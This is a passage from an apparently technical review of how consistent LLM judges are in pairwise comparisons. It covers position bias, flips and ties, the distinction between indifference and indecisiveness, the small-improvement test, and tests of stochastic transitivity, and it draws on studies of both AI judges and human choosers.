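None of the six judges produced a full cycle in either collection after Brocai and Becker combined the two orders. Almost all the transitivity violations they found involved ties, where A tied with B and B tied with C, but A did not tie with C.

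Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, found flips that were harder to explain by similar quality. Four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters chose which of two passages was more relevant to a search query. Human assessors had graded the passages from 0 to 3, and the researchers sorted them into "best", "acceptable" and "unacceptable" for each query. Each model saw a pair in both orders and had to pick a winner each time. If it picked different passages, the pair counted as a tie.

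Depending on the model and the set of queries, 24–45% of pairs were ties. Ties became more common as the grades got closer, but nearly a third of the comparisons between a best and an unacceptable passage were still ties. When a model picked the same passage in both orders, it was right 85–93% of the time. These models could therefore often recognize relevance, but their flip rates levelled off well above zero.

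In about three-quarters of the ties, the model made contradictory choices in the two orders, each with a probability above 0.95. If order had no effect, a model that found the passages nearly equal would have given probabilities near 0.5. A probability of 0.95 corresponds to almost 3 points on the Bradley–Terry scale, so position must have shifted the score by about that much or more in these comparisons. A strong position bias could produce such ties even if the model had noticed a difference between the passages, though Yu and colleagues interpret the ties as the model treating the passages as equally relevant.

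### Measuring the gap independently

The test becomes circular if the judge whose flips are under study also measures the quality gap. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) reports an unusually complete curve of flip rate against a gap measured this way. GPT-4.1 compared two models' answers to 500 prompts at temperature zero, using a five-point scale from −2 to 2, and Yorke averaged its verdicts over both orders of the answers. Yorke took the margin between the answers from one run and used other runs to measure how often the outcome changed between a win, a tie and a loss.

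| Margin in a separate run | Outcome changed on an identical rerun |
|---|---|
| 0 | 43.4% |
| 0.5 | 33.8% |
| 1 | 17.6% |
| 1.5 | 4.3% |
| 2 | 5.5% |

The curve rules out a judge that picks at random equally often on every pair, because such a judge's margin in one run wouldn't predict its flips in others. But the curve doesn't show that GPT-4.1 recognizes quality. A judge that compared only length would flip less often when the lengths were very different, so it could produce the same curve.

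Sorting pairs by the judge's own flips is even more misleading. Ayyagari reports a flip rate of about 40% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only for comparisons chosen because they included a flip, so the rate doesn't show that the answers were close.

Even the win rates that Xu and colleagues used weren't fully independent, because AlpacaEval's usual judge is GPT-4-Turbo. But they are averages over hundreds of prompts, so this is a milder problem than using the judge's verdict on the same pair.

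Human ratings avoid the circularity, but some pairs will seem far apart only because a rater made a mistake. If 10% of the pairs in the widest group were actually close in quality and the judge flipped on 40% of those, they would add 4 percentage points to the flip rate for wide gaps, enough to account for all the flips of the three steadiest judges on the school texts. Rating errors flatten the curve, so a steep fall is convincing even with imperfect ratings. But a flat curve could mean that either the judge or the ratings are poor.

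*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) explains why using disagreement between human raters as a substitute for the quality gap can distort a comparison between people and AI judges. Some pairs enter the high-disagreement group because their raters happened to make errors, so the selection itself makes those raters look unreliable. An AI judge whose verdicts weren't used to sort the pairs then looks better than it is. Using one group of raters to sort the pairs and another for the comparison removes this advantage.

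People and AI judges may also disagree about what makes an answer good. Brocai and Becker say this disagreement is why some verdicts still flip when the quality gap is wide.

This is a particular problem for pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer, as in the test set JudgeBench. The gap in correctness is always wide, but the two answers may be identical except for one slip in a long calculation. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges' verdicts in the original order matched the JudgeBench reference on 47–51% of the pairs where swapping the answers flipped the verdict. A figure near 50% was almost inevitable, because exactly one of the two verdicts is right when a verdict flips. Where the verdict didn't flip, it matched the reference on 60–69% of pairs, so the judges were still wrong on 31–40%.

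### Several judges on the same pair

Comparing judges is a second test and doesn't require a scale of quality. If several judges waver on the same pair, the two answers are probably close in quality, but if only one wavers, the cause is more likely to be that judge.

Judges can differ widely in how often they change a verdict when the order of the two answers is swapped. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested eight judges on LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one answer follows the instructions better. The small model Qwen3-1.7B changed 32.0% of its verdicts, while the stronger MiniMax models changed 11.7–14.7%. More than half of Qwen's flips therefore seem to reflect its own limitations. Across the eight judges, flip rates fell almost linearly as accuracy rose (r = −0.957).

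There is also evidence that different judges waver on the same comparisons. In the study that introduced the easy and hard sets, 20 graduate students judged a sample of both, with different students seeing the two orders of each pair. Their verdicts conflicted on 14.5% of the easy pairs and 33.2% of the hard ones, so the set that troubled the AI judges was also harder for people. On the hard set, a majority vote among three strong AI judges was inconsistent on 24.5% of pairs, barely better than the 25.0% for the best of the three, which suggests that they often wavered on the same pairs.

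Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, turned this comparison into a statistical model. For pair i, judge j and condition c, such as a swapped order or stricter instructions, the log-odds of choosing answer A are

ln[p / (1 − p)] = a_j q_i + b_j + δ_c + κ_jc + noise.

The panel's shared preference between the two answers is q_i, and a_j is how strongly the judge responds to it. The judge's general leaning towards A is b_j. The condition's effect has two parts, δ_c for the whole panel and κ_jc for how far this judge departs from it. To estimate how sensitive a verdict is, the method infers q_i from the other judges and calculates how much each part would change the probability.

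Both kinds of sensitivity tend to be greatest on pairs that the panel considers close, so the two parts don't neatly separate close pairs from unreliable judges. For example, a swap that adds 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73 but a probability of 0.95 only to 0.98. The model also assumes that a condition shifts a judge's log-odds by the same amount on every pair. If the order of the answers sways one judge on a single pair, the model treats that as noise.

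Ba and colleagues used these estimates to predict when a panel's majority verdict was wrong. Their risk score combined sensitivity (where they had data for it), how close the panel's preference was, and how poorly each judge's confidence matched the other judges' responses. When a wrong verdict was compared with a right one, the wrong one had the higher score 70.2% of the time on average across five test sets, versus 67.3% for the best simpler measure. Among the half of verdicts with the lowest scores, 14.7% were wrong, versus 17.4% when verdicts were ranked by the simpler measure.

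They also found that a unanimous panel can be both wrong and unstable. In one comparison from Chatbot Arena, every judge chose answer A in the original order, although the human voter had preferred B. Despite the judges' agreement, the method rated the verdict as extremely sensitive to swapping the order of the answers.

A shared position bias can make a whole panel of judges flip on the same pair even when the answers aren't close in quality. Shared flips are therefore better evidence that the answers are close when the judges have different biases. On the student essays, for example, GPT-5.4 mini's inconsistent verdicts nearly always favoured the second text, while most of Gemma 3 12B's favoured the first. If both flip on the same pair, a shared position bias can't be the reason.

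Judges can also share mistakes that have nothing to do with order. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers label 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted a label as correct if it matched the one chosen by most of 100 human annotators. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

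The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. Kohli converted this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

The nine models thus provided about as much information as two independent ones. The equivalent number was similar, 2.0, when they chose between pairs of answers. Item difficulty, measured by how much the human annotators disagreed, explained only 7–14% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy on the sentence pairs. When all nine models gave the same label, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas unanimous independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been wrong.

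Kohli measured errors rather than flips, but models that make the same mistakes may also flip for the same reasons. If none of them can follow a proof, for example, they may all flip between a valid proof and a flawed one. The panel test would then make the two proofs look close in quality, and adding more models with the same weakness wouldn't correct that error.

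## Is the judge indifferent or unable to compare?

A judge that splits its verdicts evenly between two answers may consider them equally good, or it may be unable to compare them. Suppose answer A is accurate but hard to follow, while answer B is clear but contains a few mistakes. A judge with no settled view on how much clarity makes up for a mistake could keep switching between them. Other judges could do the same, so an even split across a panel wouldn't show that the answers are equally good either. A third answer can help distinguish the two explanations.

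### Improving one answer slightly

Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, count a chooser as indifferent between two options only if she has no preference between them and they compare the same way with every third option. Whatever is better than one must be better than the other, and whatever is worse than one must be worse than the other. If she has no preference between the two but some third option breaks this pattern, she is indecisive.

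The small-improvement test applies this criterion. A researcher corrects a minor slip in A, calls the result A+, and checks that the judge prefers A+ to A. If the judge was indifferent between A and B, it must also prefer A+ to B. An indecisive judge can prefer A+ to A and still waver between A+ and B. Ok and Tserenjigmid make the same point with a small sum of money. An indecisive person may prefer an option plus the money to the option alone, yet not prefer it to the alternative.

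For example, suppose a judge scores accuracy and clarity out of 10, and prefers one answer to another only if it is at least as good on both and better on one. A scores 9 for accuracy and 4 for clarity, and B scores 5 and 8, so the judge can't rank them. Let A+ be a version of A with its clarity raised to 5. The judge prefers A+ to A, but still can't rank A+ against B, because A+ is more accurate and B is clearer.

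The improvement has to be small. If it raised A's clarity to 8, A+ would beat B even if the judge could not compare A with B. A preference for A+ over B is therefore only weak evidence of indifference, while continued wavering is stronger evidence against indifference. Repeating the test with an improved version of B makes it harder for a judge that cannot compare the two to pass by luck.

A judge with Luce's threshold can also fail the test. Suppose it detects only differences larger than 1, and A scores 0, B scores 0.5 and A+ scores 1.2. It detects that A+ is better than A but can't tell A+ from B. If a second noticeable improvement produces A++, then A++ is more than 2 points above A, while B is at most 1 point above A, so the judge must detect that A++ is better than B. If it still wavers between them, a threshold on a single scale can't be the reason.

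### Conditions on choice probabilities

Ok and Tserenjigmid express the distinction as conditions on choice probabilities, for a chooser who may face more than two options at once. Their definition of choices "induced by indifference", given earlier, assumes that she has a complete ranking, with ties allowed. Her choices are "induced by lack of strict preference" if her ranking may leave some pairs of options uncompared, and she has a positive probability of choosing an option if and only if no other available option is strictly better.

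Three axioms characterize these definitions. Each states when the chooser must sometimes pick an option from a given set.

| Axiom | She must sometimes pick the option from the set if… | Indifference | Lack of strict preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic Chernoff | she sometimes picks it from a larger set that contains this one | required | required |
| Stochastic β | in a pair, it sometimes wins against at least one option that she sometimes picks from the set | required | not required |
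| Stochastic Condorcet | in pairs, it sometimes wins against every option that she sometimes picks from the set | follows from β | required |

Ok and Tserenjigmid prove that the required axioms are also sufficient. Their three-option example of indecisiveness, described earlier, has the same form as the small-improvement test. The chooser always picks A+ over A, but picks B half the time when it is paired with either one. When offered all three, she picks A+ half the time, B half the time and never A.

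These choices violate the β axiom. She sometimes picks A over B and sometimes picks B from the three, so under β she should sometimes pick A from the three as well. The Condorcet axiom doesn't require this, because A never beats A+. Her choices are therefore consistent with having no strict preference between A and B, but not with being indifferent between them.

This conclusion holds only if "always" and "never" are literally true. Suppose she picks A over A+ in 1% of runs, and picks A from all three in 1% of runs. Every choice probability is now positive, so all three axioms hold automatically. The same is true of AI judges, because their choice probabilities are never exactly zero. Counting verdicts doesn't solve the problem, because an outcome with a 1% chance will be missing from 50 runs about 60% of the time, so the same judge could pass or fail by luck.

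Ok and Tserenjigmid caution that meeting the definition of indifference doesn't prove indifference, and the same caveat applies to a lack of strict preference. They also define a third kind of chooser, who has a complete ranking but occasionally experiments with worse options. That definition takes the size of the probabilities into account and excludes the 99% version of the example. The even splits between B and each of the other options would make all three equal, but the chooser in the example picks A+ more often than A whenever both are on offer.

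### The test for a noisy judge

The Bradley–Terry model gives the small-improvement test a form that doesn't depend on zeros. The log-odds of its choice probabilities add up:

ln[P(A+,B) / P(B,A+)] = ln[P(A+,A) / P(A,A+)] + ln[P(A,B) / P(B,A)].

If A and B have equal scores, the last term is zero, so if A+ beats A in 90% of runs, it should also beat B in 90%. If A wins between 45% and 55% of its runs against B, A+ should still beat B in 88% to 92%. An observed rate near 60% is evidence against indifference, and 50 runs on each pair are enough to distinguish 60% from 90%. When the scores are exactly equal, the prediction doesn't depend on the logistic formula, because any judge whose choice probabilities depend only on the two answers' scores must pick A+ over A and A+ over B with the same probability.

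The table shows what five judges would do. A++ improves on A+, and the judge recognizes this improvement as readily as the one from A to A+. The table assumes that both improvements are too small to make up for B's greater clarity.

| Judge | A beats B | A+ beats A | A+ beats B | A++ beats B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, equal scores for A and B | 50% | 90% | 90% | 99% |
| Threshold, B slightly better than A | 50% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
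| Can't rank B against the others | 50% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Ranks by accuracy in half its runs and by clarity in the rest | 50% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Always guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Comparing A+ with A first is essential, because otherwise a judge that guesses would look indecisive. The test can show that A and B aren't equal for the judge, but it can't distinguish an indecisive judge from one that alternates between two orderings.

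A serious objection to using the test this way is that a judge that ranks A and B as exactly equal could fail it because the judge's noise differs between pairs. A+ and A share nearly every sentence, so the judge only has to notice the correction. Comparing A+ with B means weighing two different texts, which may be much harder. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 90% win rate corresponds to a gap of 2.2. If the judge's noise were 5.4 times as large when it compared A+ with B, the same gap would give a win rate of only 60%.

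One remedy is to rewrite A+ so that it resembles A no more than B does, and then compare the rewritten version with A. This works only if rewriting A+ doesn't change its quality, which is hard to guarantee.

Another test is to let the judge reason for longer, or give it more information such as a reference solution, and see whether its verdicts become more consistent. If A and B are equal and the comparison is noisy, A+ should beat B more often, while A and B should still each win half the time against each other. Halving the noise in the example would raise A+'s win rate against B from 60% to 69%. If the judge cannot weigh accuracy against clarity, neither rate should change much.

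A third possibility is that the judge starts to favour A or B consistently. Ok and Tserenjigmid note that a chooser may be indecisive because she lacks information about the options or about her own tastes. A judge that was indecisive for either reason could settle on one option once it had that information. Researchers would have to check this over many runs, because a judge that argues for accuracy in one run and for clarity in the next may sound certain each time and still split its verdicts evenly.

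People sometimes settle on a ranking as they repeat their choices. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024), an earlier version of Dohmen and Gerasimou's lottery study, reports that 57.5% of participants fitted a ranking without ties at the end of the experiment, nearly twice as many as at the beginning. They also decided faster, although they had received no feedback. But people can remember earlier rounds, while an AI judge usually starts each run afresh, so giving the judge longer to reason within a run is closer to what the participants did than giving it more runs.

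### People who may pick several options or none

An experimenter can also give the chooser options besides naming one winner. Gerasimou (2026) did this in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* to look for indifference and indecisiveness in people. *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab* (2021), an earlier account of the same experiment, gives more detail.

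The 282 participants chose among six bundles of gift cards, each worth £20. They saw each of 50 menus once. Each menu had two, three or four bundles, and participants could select as many as they liked. Half of them had to select at least one, while the other half could put off the choice at a small cost.

The rewards discouraged careless answers. At the end, one randomly chosen menu determined the reward. A participant who had selected only some of its bundles then picked one to keep, and lost part of a cash payment if she picked one she hadn't selected. If she had selected them all, she received one at random. Anyone with a favourite therefore had a reason not to select the whole menu.

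Gerasimou compared each person's choices with three models. The first assumes the person can rank all the bundles, with ties allowed. The other two allow for the person being unable to compare some bundles. In the second model, the person selects every bundle that no other bundle on the menu beats. In the third, the person selects the best bundle if there is one and otherwise puts off the choice.

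When a person can postpone choosing, indifference and indecisiveness may lead to different actions. In the last model, someone who is indifferent between A and B selects both, and someone who can't compare them selects neither. In the model without postponement, a person selects both in either case, so only choices from other menus can distinguish the two explanations, as in the small-improvement test.

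One of the three models fitted about 55% of participants well. A complete ranking was the best explanation for 33%, and a ranking with gaps for 22%. In the earlier account, where the percentages differ slightly, nearly two-thirds of the people with gaps showed the predicted distinction between indifference and indecisiveness. So the two can be told apart in practice, at least in people. But some of these fits were only approximate, and no model explained the other 45% well.

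Being allowed to postpone choices also made people more consistent. Among participants who could postpone, 12.6% made choices that fitted a complete ranking perfectly, ignoring the choices they postponed, compared with 3.6% of those who had to choose. Of the 17 perfectly consistent people who could postpone, 14 had done so at least once. Postponing leaves fewer choices that could conflict, but the difference remained after a correction based on simulated random choosers. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues had found the same effect in experiments with real goods, reported in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*.

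If AI judges behaved similarly, some of their inconsistency would come from being told to pick a winner. But a judge has no money at stake, so it has less reason than Gerasimou's participants to answer "both" only when it has no favourite.

People who decline to choose may still have a preference. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. One group of 60 had to choose a patient in each of 15 cases, while another group of 62 could also choose a coin flip. Across all 15 cases, the first group cast 751 votes for the more popular patient and 149 for the other. The second group cast 581 and 74, with another 275 votes for a coin flip.

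If the coin-flippers had been indifferent, they should have split evenly between the two patients when forced to choose. The more popular patients would then have received 77% of the votes in the first group, but they received 83%. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the coin-flippers would have chosen the more popular patient. So declining to choose didn't mean that the patients seemed equal to them.

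McElfresh and colleagues list several other reasons for indecision. Both options may be too poor to endorse or too attractive to give up, or each may be better in a different respect. An AI judge that calls two useless answers "equal" may likewise be rejecting both.

### Judges that may answer "equal"

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes forced choice, where a rater picks one option, from response-set elicitation, where the rater picks every option that seems reasonable (the response set). The paper proves that, even if raters make no errors, forced choices reveal their response sets only when every possible set has its own option.

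If raters can answer only "A" or "B", a 50–50 split could mean that half accept only A and half accept only B. It could also mean that every rater accepts both and picks one at random. Adding the option "either" separates these cases, but raters might choose it because they are indifferent or because they are unable to compare A and B.

Response sets could also separate indifference from inability to compare if the options were "A wins", "tie" and "B wins". A judge that accepts only "tie" treats the answers as equal. A judge that accepts "A wins" and "B wins" but not "tie" finds either verdict reasonable without treating the answers as equal, which is much closer to being unable to compare them.

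In Guerdan and colleagues' own case study, five AI judges rated the toxicity of single comments. The human raters had to choose one label, and the data combined "not toxic" and "hard to say", so nobody could know how many raters in that combined group would also have accepted "toxic". Which judge best matched the human decisions to allow or block a comment depended on this share. Claude Sonnet 3.5 did if the share was 20% or less, but at 30% it matched 55% of the decisions, compared with 84% for Mistral Small. The usual measure, agreement with the majority label, favoured Claude in both cases.

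*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* also let its four judges answer "Equal" on the same 1,200 pairs of news summaries. The table shows the results when the article came before the summaries.

| Judge | Same winner in both orders | Winner changed with the order | "Equal" in one order only | "Equal" in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.1% | 24.0% | 13.7% | 5.3% |
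| GPT-5-mini | 48.2% | 12.8% | 26.4% | 12.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 53.3% | 14.3% | 24.2% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30.2% | 69.8% | 0.1% | 0% |

Stable abstention, the study's term for answering "Equal" in both orders, was much rarer than answering "Equal" in only one. Across both prompt layouts, the three judges that used the option answered "Equal" in at least one order on 1,643 pairs. On three-quarters of those pairs, they picked a winner in the other order.

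A small quality gap combined with position bias can make a judge pick A in one order and return "Equal" in the other. Suppose a judge rates A 0.5 points above B, adds 0.8 points to whichever answer comes first, and returns "Equal" when the difference is below 1 point. With A first, A leads by 1.3 points and wins. With B first, B leads by 0.3 points and the judge returns "Equal", even though it still rates A higher before adding the position bonus.

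The stable ties carry some information. GPT-5-mini returned "Equal" in 25.8% of its verdicts. If those verdicts had fallen on pairs at random, only 6.7% of pairs would have been ties in both orders, but 12.6% were. The summaries in stable ties were also somewhat more alike in meaning than those in pairs where the judge chose a winner both times. Similar texts are more likely to be equally good, although two nearly identical summaries can differ in one important fact.

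Merely offering the judges an "Equal" option didn't make them more consistent overall, although it did make people more consistent in the experiments. Under the plain instructions, reversals of the winner became rarer in seven of eight combinations of judge and prompt layout. But the total share of pairs with conflicting verdicts, including pairs judged "Equal" in only one order, rose in six of the eight. With the article first, DeepSeek used "Equal" on just one pair, yet its reversals rose from 53.2% to 69.8%, so the changed wording alone seems to have affected its choices.

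When the judges could answer "Equal" and wrote notes on each summary before comparing the two on consistency, informativeness, coherence and fluency, they gave 44–65% fewer conflicting verdicts than when they used the same criteria without notes or an "Equal" option. But they answered "Equal" in both orders in 51–67% of comparisons and picked the same winner in only 9–29%. When they had notes but no "Equal" option, swapping the order still reversed 27–63% of verdicts. The judges also reused the same notes in both orders, which may have made their verdicts more alike.

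Longer reasoning had a different effect on GPT-OSS-120b under the plain instructions. On identical pairs, its share of "Equal" verdicts fell from 12.7% at low reasoning effort to 5.8% at medium and 2.3% at high. Many of the ties at low effort therefore didn't reflect a stable judgment that the summaries were equal. But these figures come from a single pass at each setting, and a lower share of ties doesn't show that the judge would pick the same winner every time.

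Showing a judge two identical texts tests whether it uses the "Equal" option when it should. A judge that picks a winner between them uses the option too rarely. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) defines the equality detection rate as the share of identical or nearly identical pairs that a judge calls a tie. A high rate shows that the judge can recognize sameness, but not why it answers "Equal" when two texts differ.

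None of the studies of AI judges discussed here runs the small-improvement test, and an "Equal" option can't replace it. The summary judges could choose a winner or "Equal", but had no separate option for summaries they couldn't compare. Researchers could start with the 404 stable ties. They could correct one small error in one summary of each pair, confirm that the judge prefers the corrected version to the original, and then check whether it also prefers the corrected version to the other summary.

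## Could a single ordering have produced the verdicts?

A judge with one ranking of the answers can still contradict itself, because its verdicts are noisy. How much contradiction a single ranking can explain depends on the kind of noise allowed. Weak stochastic transitivity is the most lenient standard, requiring only that the judge pick the higher-ranked answer in at least half its runs on every pair. Strong stochastic transitivity tests the narrower idea that the judge gives each answer one score and assesses every answer equally reliably.

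### Two cycles of different strength

The mild cycle from the first section, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A in 60% of runs each, fits a mixture of orderings but no single ranking. The mixture works because P(A,C) is 0.4 and

0.6 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8,

which is within the triangle inequality's limit of 1.

If each answer beats the next in 80% of runs, the sum becomes 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.4, so no mixture of orderings could have produced these verdicts either. The judge's preferences must then depend on which two answers it is comparing. Tversky's attribute-by-attribute rule would have this effect, and so would a position bias if the researchers always showed each pair in the same order.

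### One ordering with unequal noise

Failing strong stochastic transitivity proves much less. Suppose a judge's average scores for A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. Its impressions of B and C hardly vary, with a standard deviation of 0.1, but its impression of A has a standard deviation of 3, perhaps because A is a long and difficult proof. If the noise is normal and independent, then

P(A,B) = Φ(1 / √(3² + 0.1²)) ≈ 0.63

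P(B,C) = Φ(1 / √(0.1² + 0.1²)) ≈ 1.00

P(A,C) = Φ(2 / √(3² + 0.1²)) ≈ 0.75,

where Φ converts a gap in standard deviations into a probability. Strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least as often as B does, which is practically always. A wins only 75% of the time, although the judge has one average score per answer and one ordering.

Si describes a condition called moderate stochastic transitivity, which allows for such cases. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A must beat C more often than the smaller of those two rates, unless all three rates are equal. In the example, 0.75 is more than 0.63, so the condition holds.

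The model behind this condition gives each answer a single score, u, and each pair of answers its own difficulty, c. The probability of choosing A over B depends on (u_A − u_B) / c(A,B). In Si's illustration, laptops that differ only in colour are easier to compare than laptops with different brands, operating systems and storage. Difficulty has to behave like distance, so c(A,C) can't be greater than c(A,B) + c(B,C).

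The condition follows from that restriction. Suppose A is 1 point above B, B is 1 point above C, and both comparisons have difficulty 1, so both ratios are 1. A is then 2 points above C, and the restriction limits the difficulty of comparing A and C to 2. Their ratio is therefore at least 1, so A must beat C at least as often as it beats B.

If difficulty doesn't have to behave like distance, a single ordering implies only weak stochastic transitivity. The hard comparison from the first section, with rates of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.60, meets that condition. On a logistic curve, though, a single ordering explains these rates only if A and C are about eleven times as hard to compare as either of the other pairs.

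| Pattern | P(A,B) | P(B,C) | P(A,C) | Strong | Moderate | Weak | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal noise | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.75 | fails | holds | holds | holds |
| Hard comparison | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | fails | fails | holds | fails |
| Cycle at 60% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | fails | fails | fails | holds |
| Cycle at 80% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | fails | fails | fails | fails |

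The violations Chawla and colleagues found therefore don't by themselves rule out a single ordering. Unequal noise can't explain a full cycle, such as their example of the athlete, the executive and the old woman. But their deficit averages cycles together with milder shortfalls, so we can't tell from its size how many triples break the weak condition.

Unequal noise can also look like several orderings. The judge with the variable impression of A effectively ranks the answers A > B > C in 63% of runs, B > C > A in 25% and B > A > C in 12%. Chawla and colleagues' formula converts those shares to an effective number of 2.4 orderings. Their fitted model allows noise within each ordering, so it might give a different number. But extra orderings in a fit don't have to represent separate points of view.

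### How many answers and how many runs

Passing a test on three answers is weak evidence of an ordering. Si calculates that if the choice probabilities were random numbers between 0 and 1, three answers would satisfy weak stochastic transitivity 75% of the time and the triangle inequality 67% of the time. With five answers, the shares fall to 12% and 5%. With seven, only 5,040 of the 2,097,152 possible patterns of majority verdicts (0.24%) are transitive.

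A judge can fail a test through sampling error alone, especially when the true rates are close to one half. Suppose a Bradley–Terry judge picks A over B in 55% of runs, B over C in 55% and A over C in 60%. With 21 runs per pair, its majority verdicts form a cycle about 17% of the time, although its preferences contain none. With 101 runs, this falls to about 4%. More runs don't help if the judge is exactly indifferent among the three answers, because each majority is then equally likely to go either way, and a quarter of such triples form cycles. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore want "evidence beyond a reasonable doubt" before anyone calls a person's preferences intransitive.

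The usual statistical tests assume transitivity and look for evidence against it, so a judge can pass merely because it made too few comparisons. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) instead takes a violation of weak stochastic transitivity as the null hypothesis. The test finds the intransitive set of choice probabilities that best fits the data and measures how much worse it fits than the observed rates. Transitivity counts as established, at the 5% level, if the test statistic exceeds 4.23.

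Suppose A beats B in 60% of runs, B beats C in 60% and A beats C in 70%. With 50 runs per pair, the statistic is 4.03, just short of the threshold. With 100 runs per pair, it is 8.05, which passes. The threshold is the same for any number of answers, but every triple has to pass it, so a single close triple can prevent a positive result.

Toyoda's method also works when rates are exactly one half. An earlier test by Haddenhorst and colleagues (2021) assumes that no pair is that close. In Toyoda's simulation of a case with two exact ties, the older test gave a false result of transitivity far more than 5% of the time, and its error rate rose with the number of runs.

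Exact ties matter because Luce's threshold judge splits evenly between A and B and between B and C, but always picks A over C. Strictly speaking, it fails even weak stochastic transitivity. C wins at least half its runs against B, and B at least half against A, so C should win at least half against A, but it never does. If the judge picked A over B and B over C even slightly more than half the time, the condition would hold. A violation that depends on exact ties is therefore poor evidence against a single ordering.

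### Testing the size of the gaps

Some judges report how much better one answer is than another, for instance on a scale from −2 to 2. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) splits these margins into a linear part, which can be reproduced by giving each answer a single score and taking the differences, and a cyclic part, which can't.

Suppose a judge puts A ahead of B by 1 point on average, B ahead of C by 1 point, and A ahead of C by only 0.5. If each answer had a single score, the last margin would have to be 2. The best-fitting scores are 0.5, 0 and −0.5, which predict margins of 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Each prediction is off by 0.5, and these errors form the cyclic part. The test adds up the squared errors, weighted by the number of comparisons. With ten comparisons per pair, the total is 10 × 3 × 0.5² = 7.5. If the margins vary between runs with a standard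 deviation of 1, a total above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

This test detects much smaller departures than a count of cycles. Singh and Davidov simulated 30 items with ten comparisons per pair and added a cyclic part to two triples. Their test detected the cyclic part in 81.8% of simulations. A traditional test, which counts cycles among majority verdicts, detected it in 7.8%, barely above its false-alarm rate.

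Because of this sensitivity, a "cyclic part" needn't contain a cycle. In the example, A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, so the judge ranks the answers consistently. The scale alone can cause the misfit. If the true margins are 1.5, 1.5 and 3, but the scale stops at 2, the judge reports the largest margin as 2 and the margins no longer add up. When Singh and Davidov applied their test to nine seasons of professional basketball, it rejected a single scale of team strength in all nine. A rejection for an AI judge therefore shows that one score per answer doesn't reproduce the margins, but it may still be possible to rank the answers.

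The same caution applies to *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), in which Ford, Bahk and colleagues asked language models to put numbers on a person's preferences. If the person would pay 30 dollars for one item and 20 for another, 10 dollars should exactly compensate them for swapping the first for the second. They conclude that no single utility function can faithfully summarize the models' numbers. But a model that answered 5 dollars instead of 10 would still have ranked the first item above the second.

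A count of cycles can also mislead because the share of triples expected to form cycles can depend on the length of the list. In a Bradley–Terry model with equally spaced items, this share falls towards zero as the list grows, because most triples then contain items that are far apart. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) had three small open language models compare people waiting for housing or emergency treatment. The language models' share stayed roughly constant as the list grew, and Pokharel and colleagues take this as a departure from that Bradley–Terry model.

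However, they varied the length of the list by drawing random subsets of the same cases. On average, a random subset contains the same share of cyclic triples as the full list, whatever produced the verdicts. The share would therefore also have stayed constant for a Bradley–Terry judge, so the result is no evidence against a single ordering.

### Llama models choosing between gambles

Song and colleagues had ten Llama models choose between gambles, wording each question in six ways. They gave the chances as fractions or percentages, and the prizes as plain numbers, with a dollar sign, or with the word "dollars". Across five sets of five gambles, this came to 60,000 choices.

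For each model, set and wording, Song and colleagues calculated two Bayes factors, one for weak stochastic transitivity and one for a mixture of orderings. A Bayes factor divides the probability of the observed choices under the condition being tested by their probability under a model that allows any rates. They counted a factor above 3.16 as substantial evidence for the condition, one below 0.316 as substantial evidence against it, and anything in between as inconclusive.

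These thresholds aren't equally easy to reach. If all sets of choice probabilities are equally likely beforehand, the Bayes factor is the permitted region's share of the probability after seeing the data, divided by its share before. For weak stochastic transitivity, the share before is 12%, so the factor can't exceed about 8.5. For a mixture, it is 5%, so the factor can reach 20. The data count as a violation only if the region's share falls below about 4% for weak stochastic transitivity, or 2% for a mixture.

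Ten of the 11 violations were of the mixture model, and only one was of weak stochastic transitivity. Six of the 11 occurred when the question combined percentages with dollar signs, so the wording probably mattered, although the numbers are small. These tests almost never ruled out a single ordering.

All the versions that showed violations had been tuned for chat or instructions, and Song and colleagues suspect that this tuning made answers more varied. Alternatively, the untuned models may have split their choices too evenly to produce any violations.

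Combining the data may also have hidden violations. Song and colleagues added up the choices from both orders of presentation before testing, so a model that always picked the first gamble would have passed as a mixture of orderings.

### Moral choices, one order at a time

Wasson and colleagues treated the two orders of presentation separately. They gave five newer models pairs of short scenes and asked which was morally worse, for example a boy setting traps to kill stray cats or an ambassador mocking Americans while in Britain. Each scene violated one of seven moral principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for others' physical well-being. The scenes were divided into six groups, from most to least severe. With two orders for each group, there were 12 sets of 21 choices per model, or 60 sets in all.

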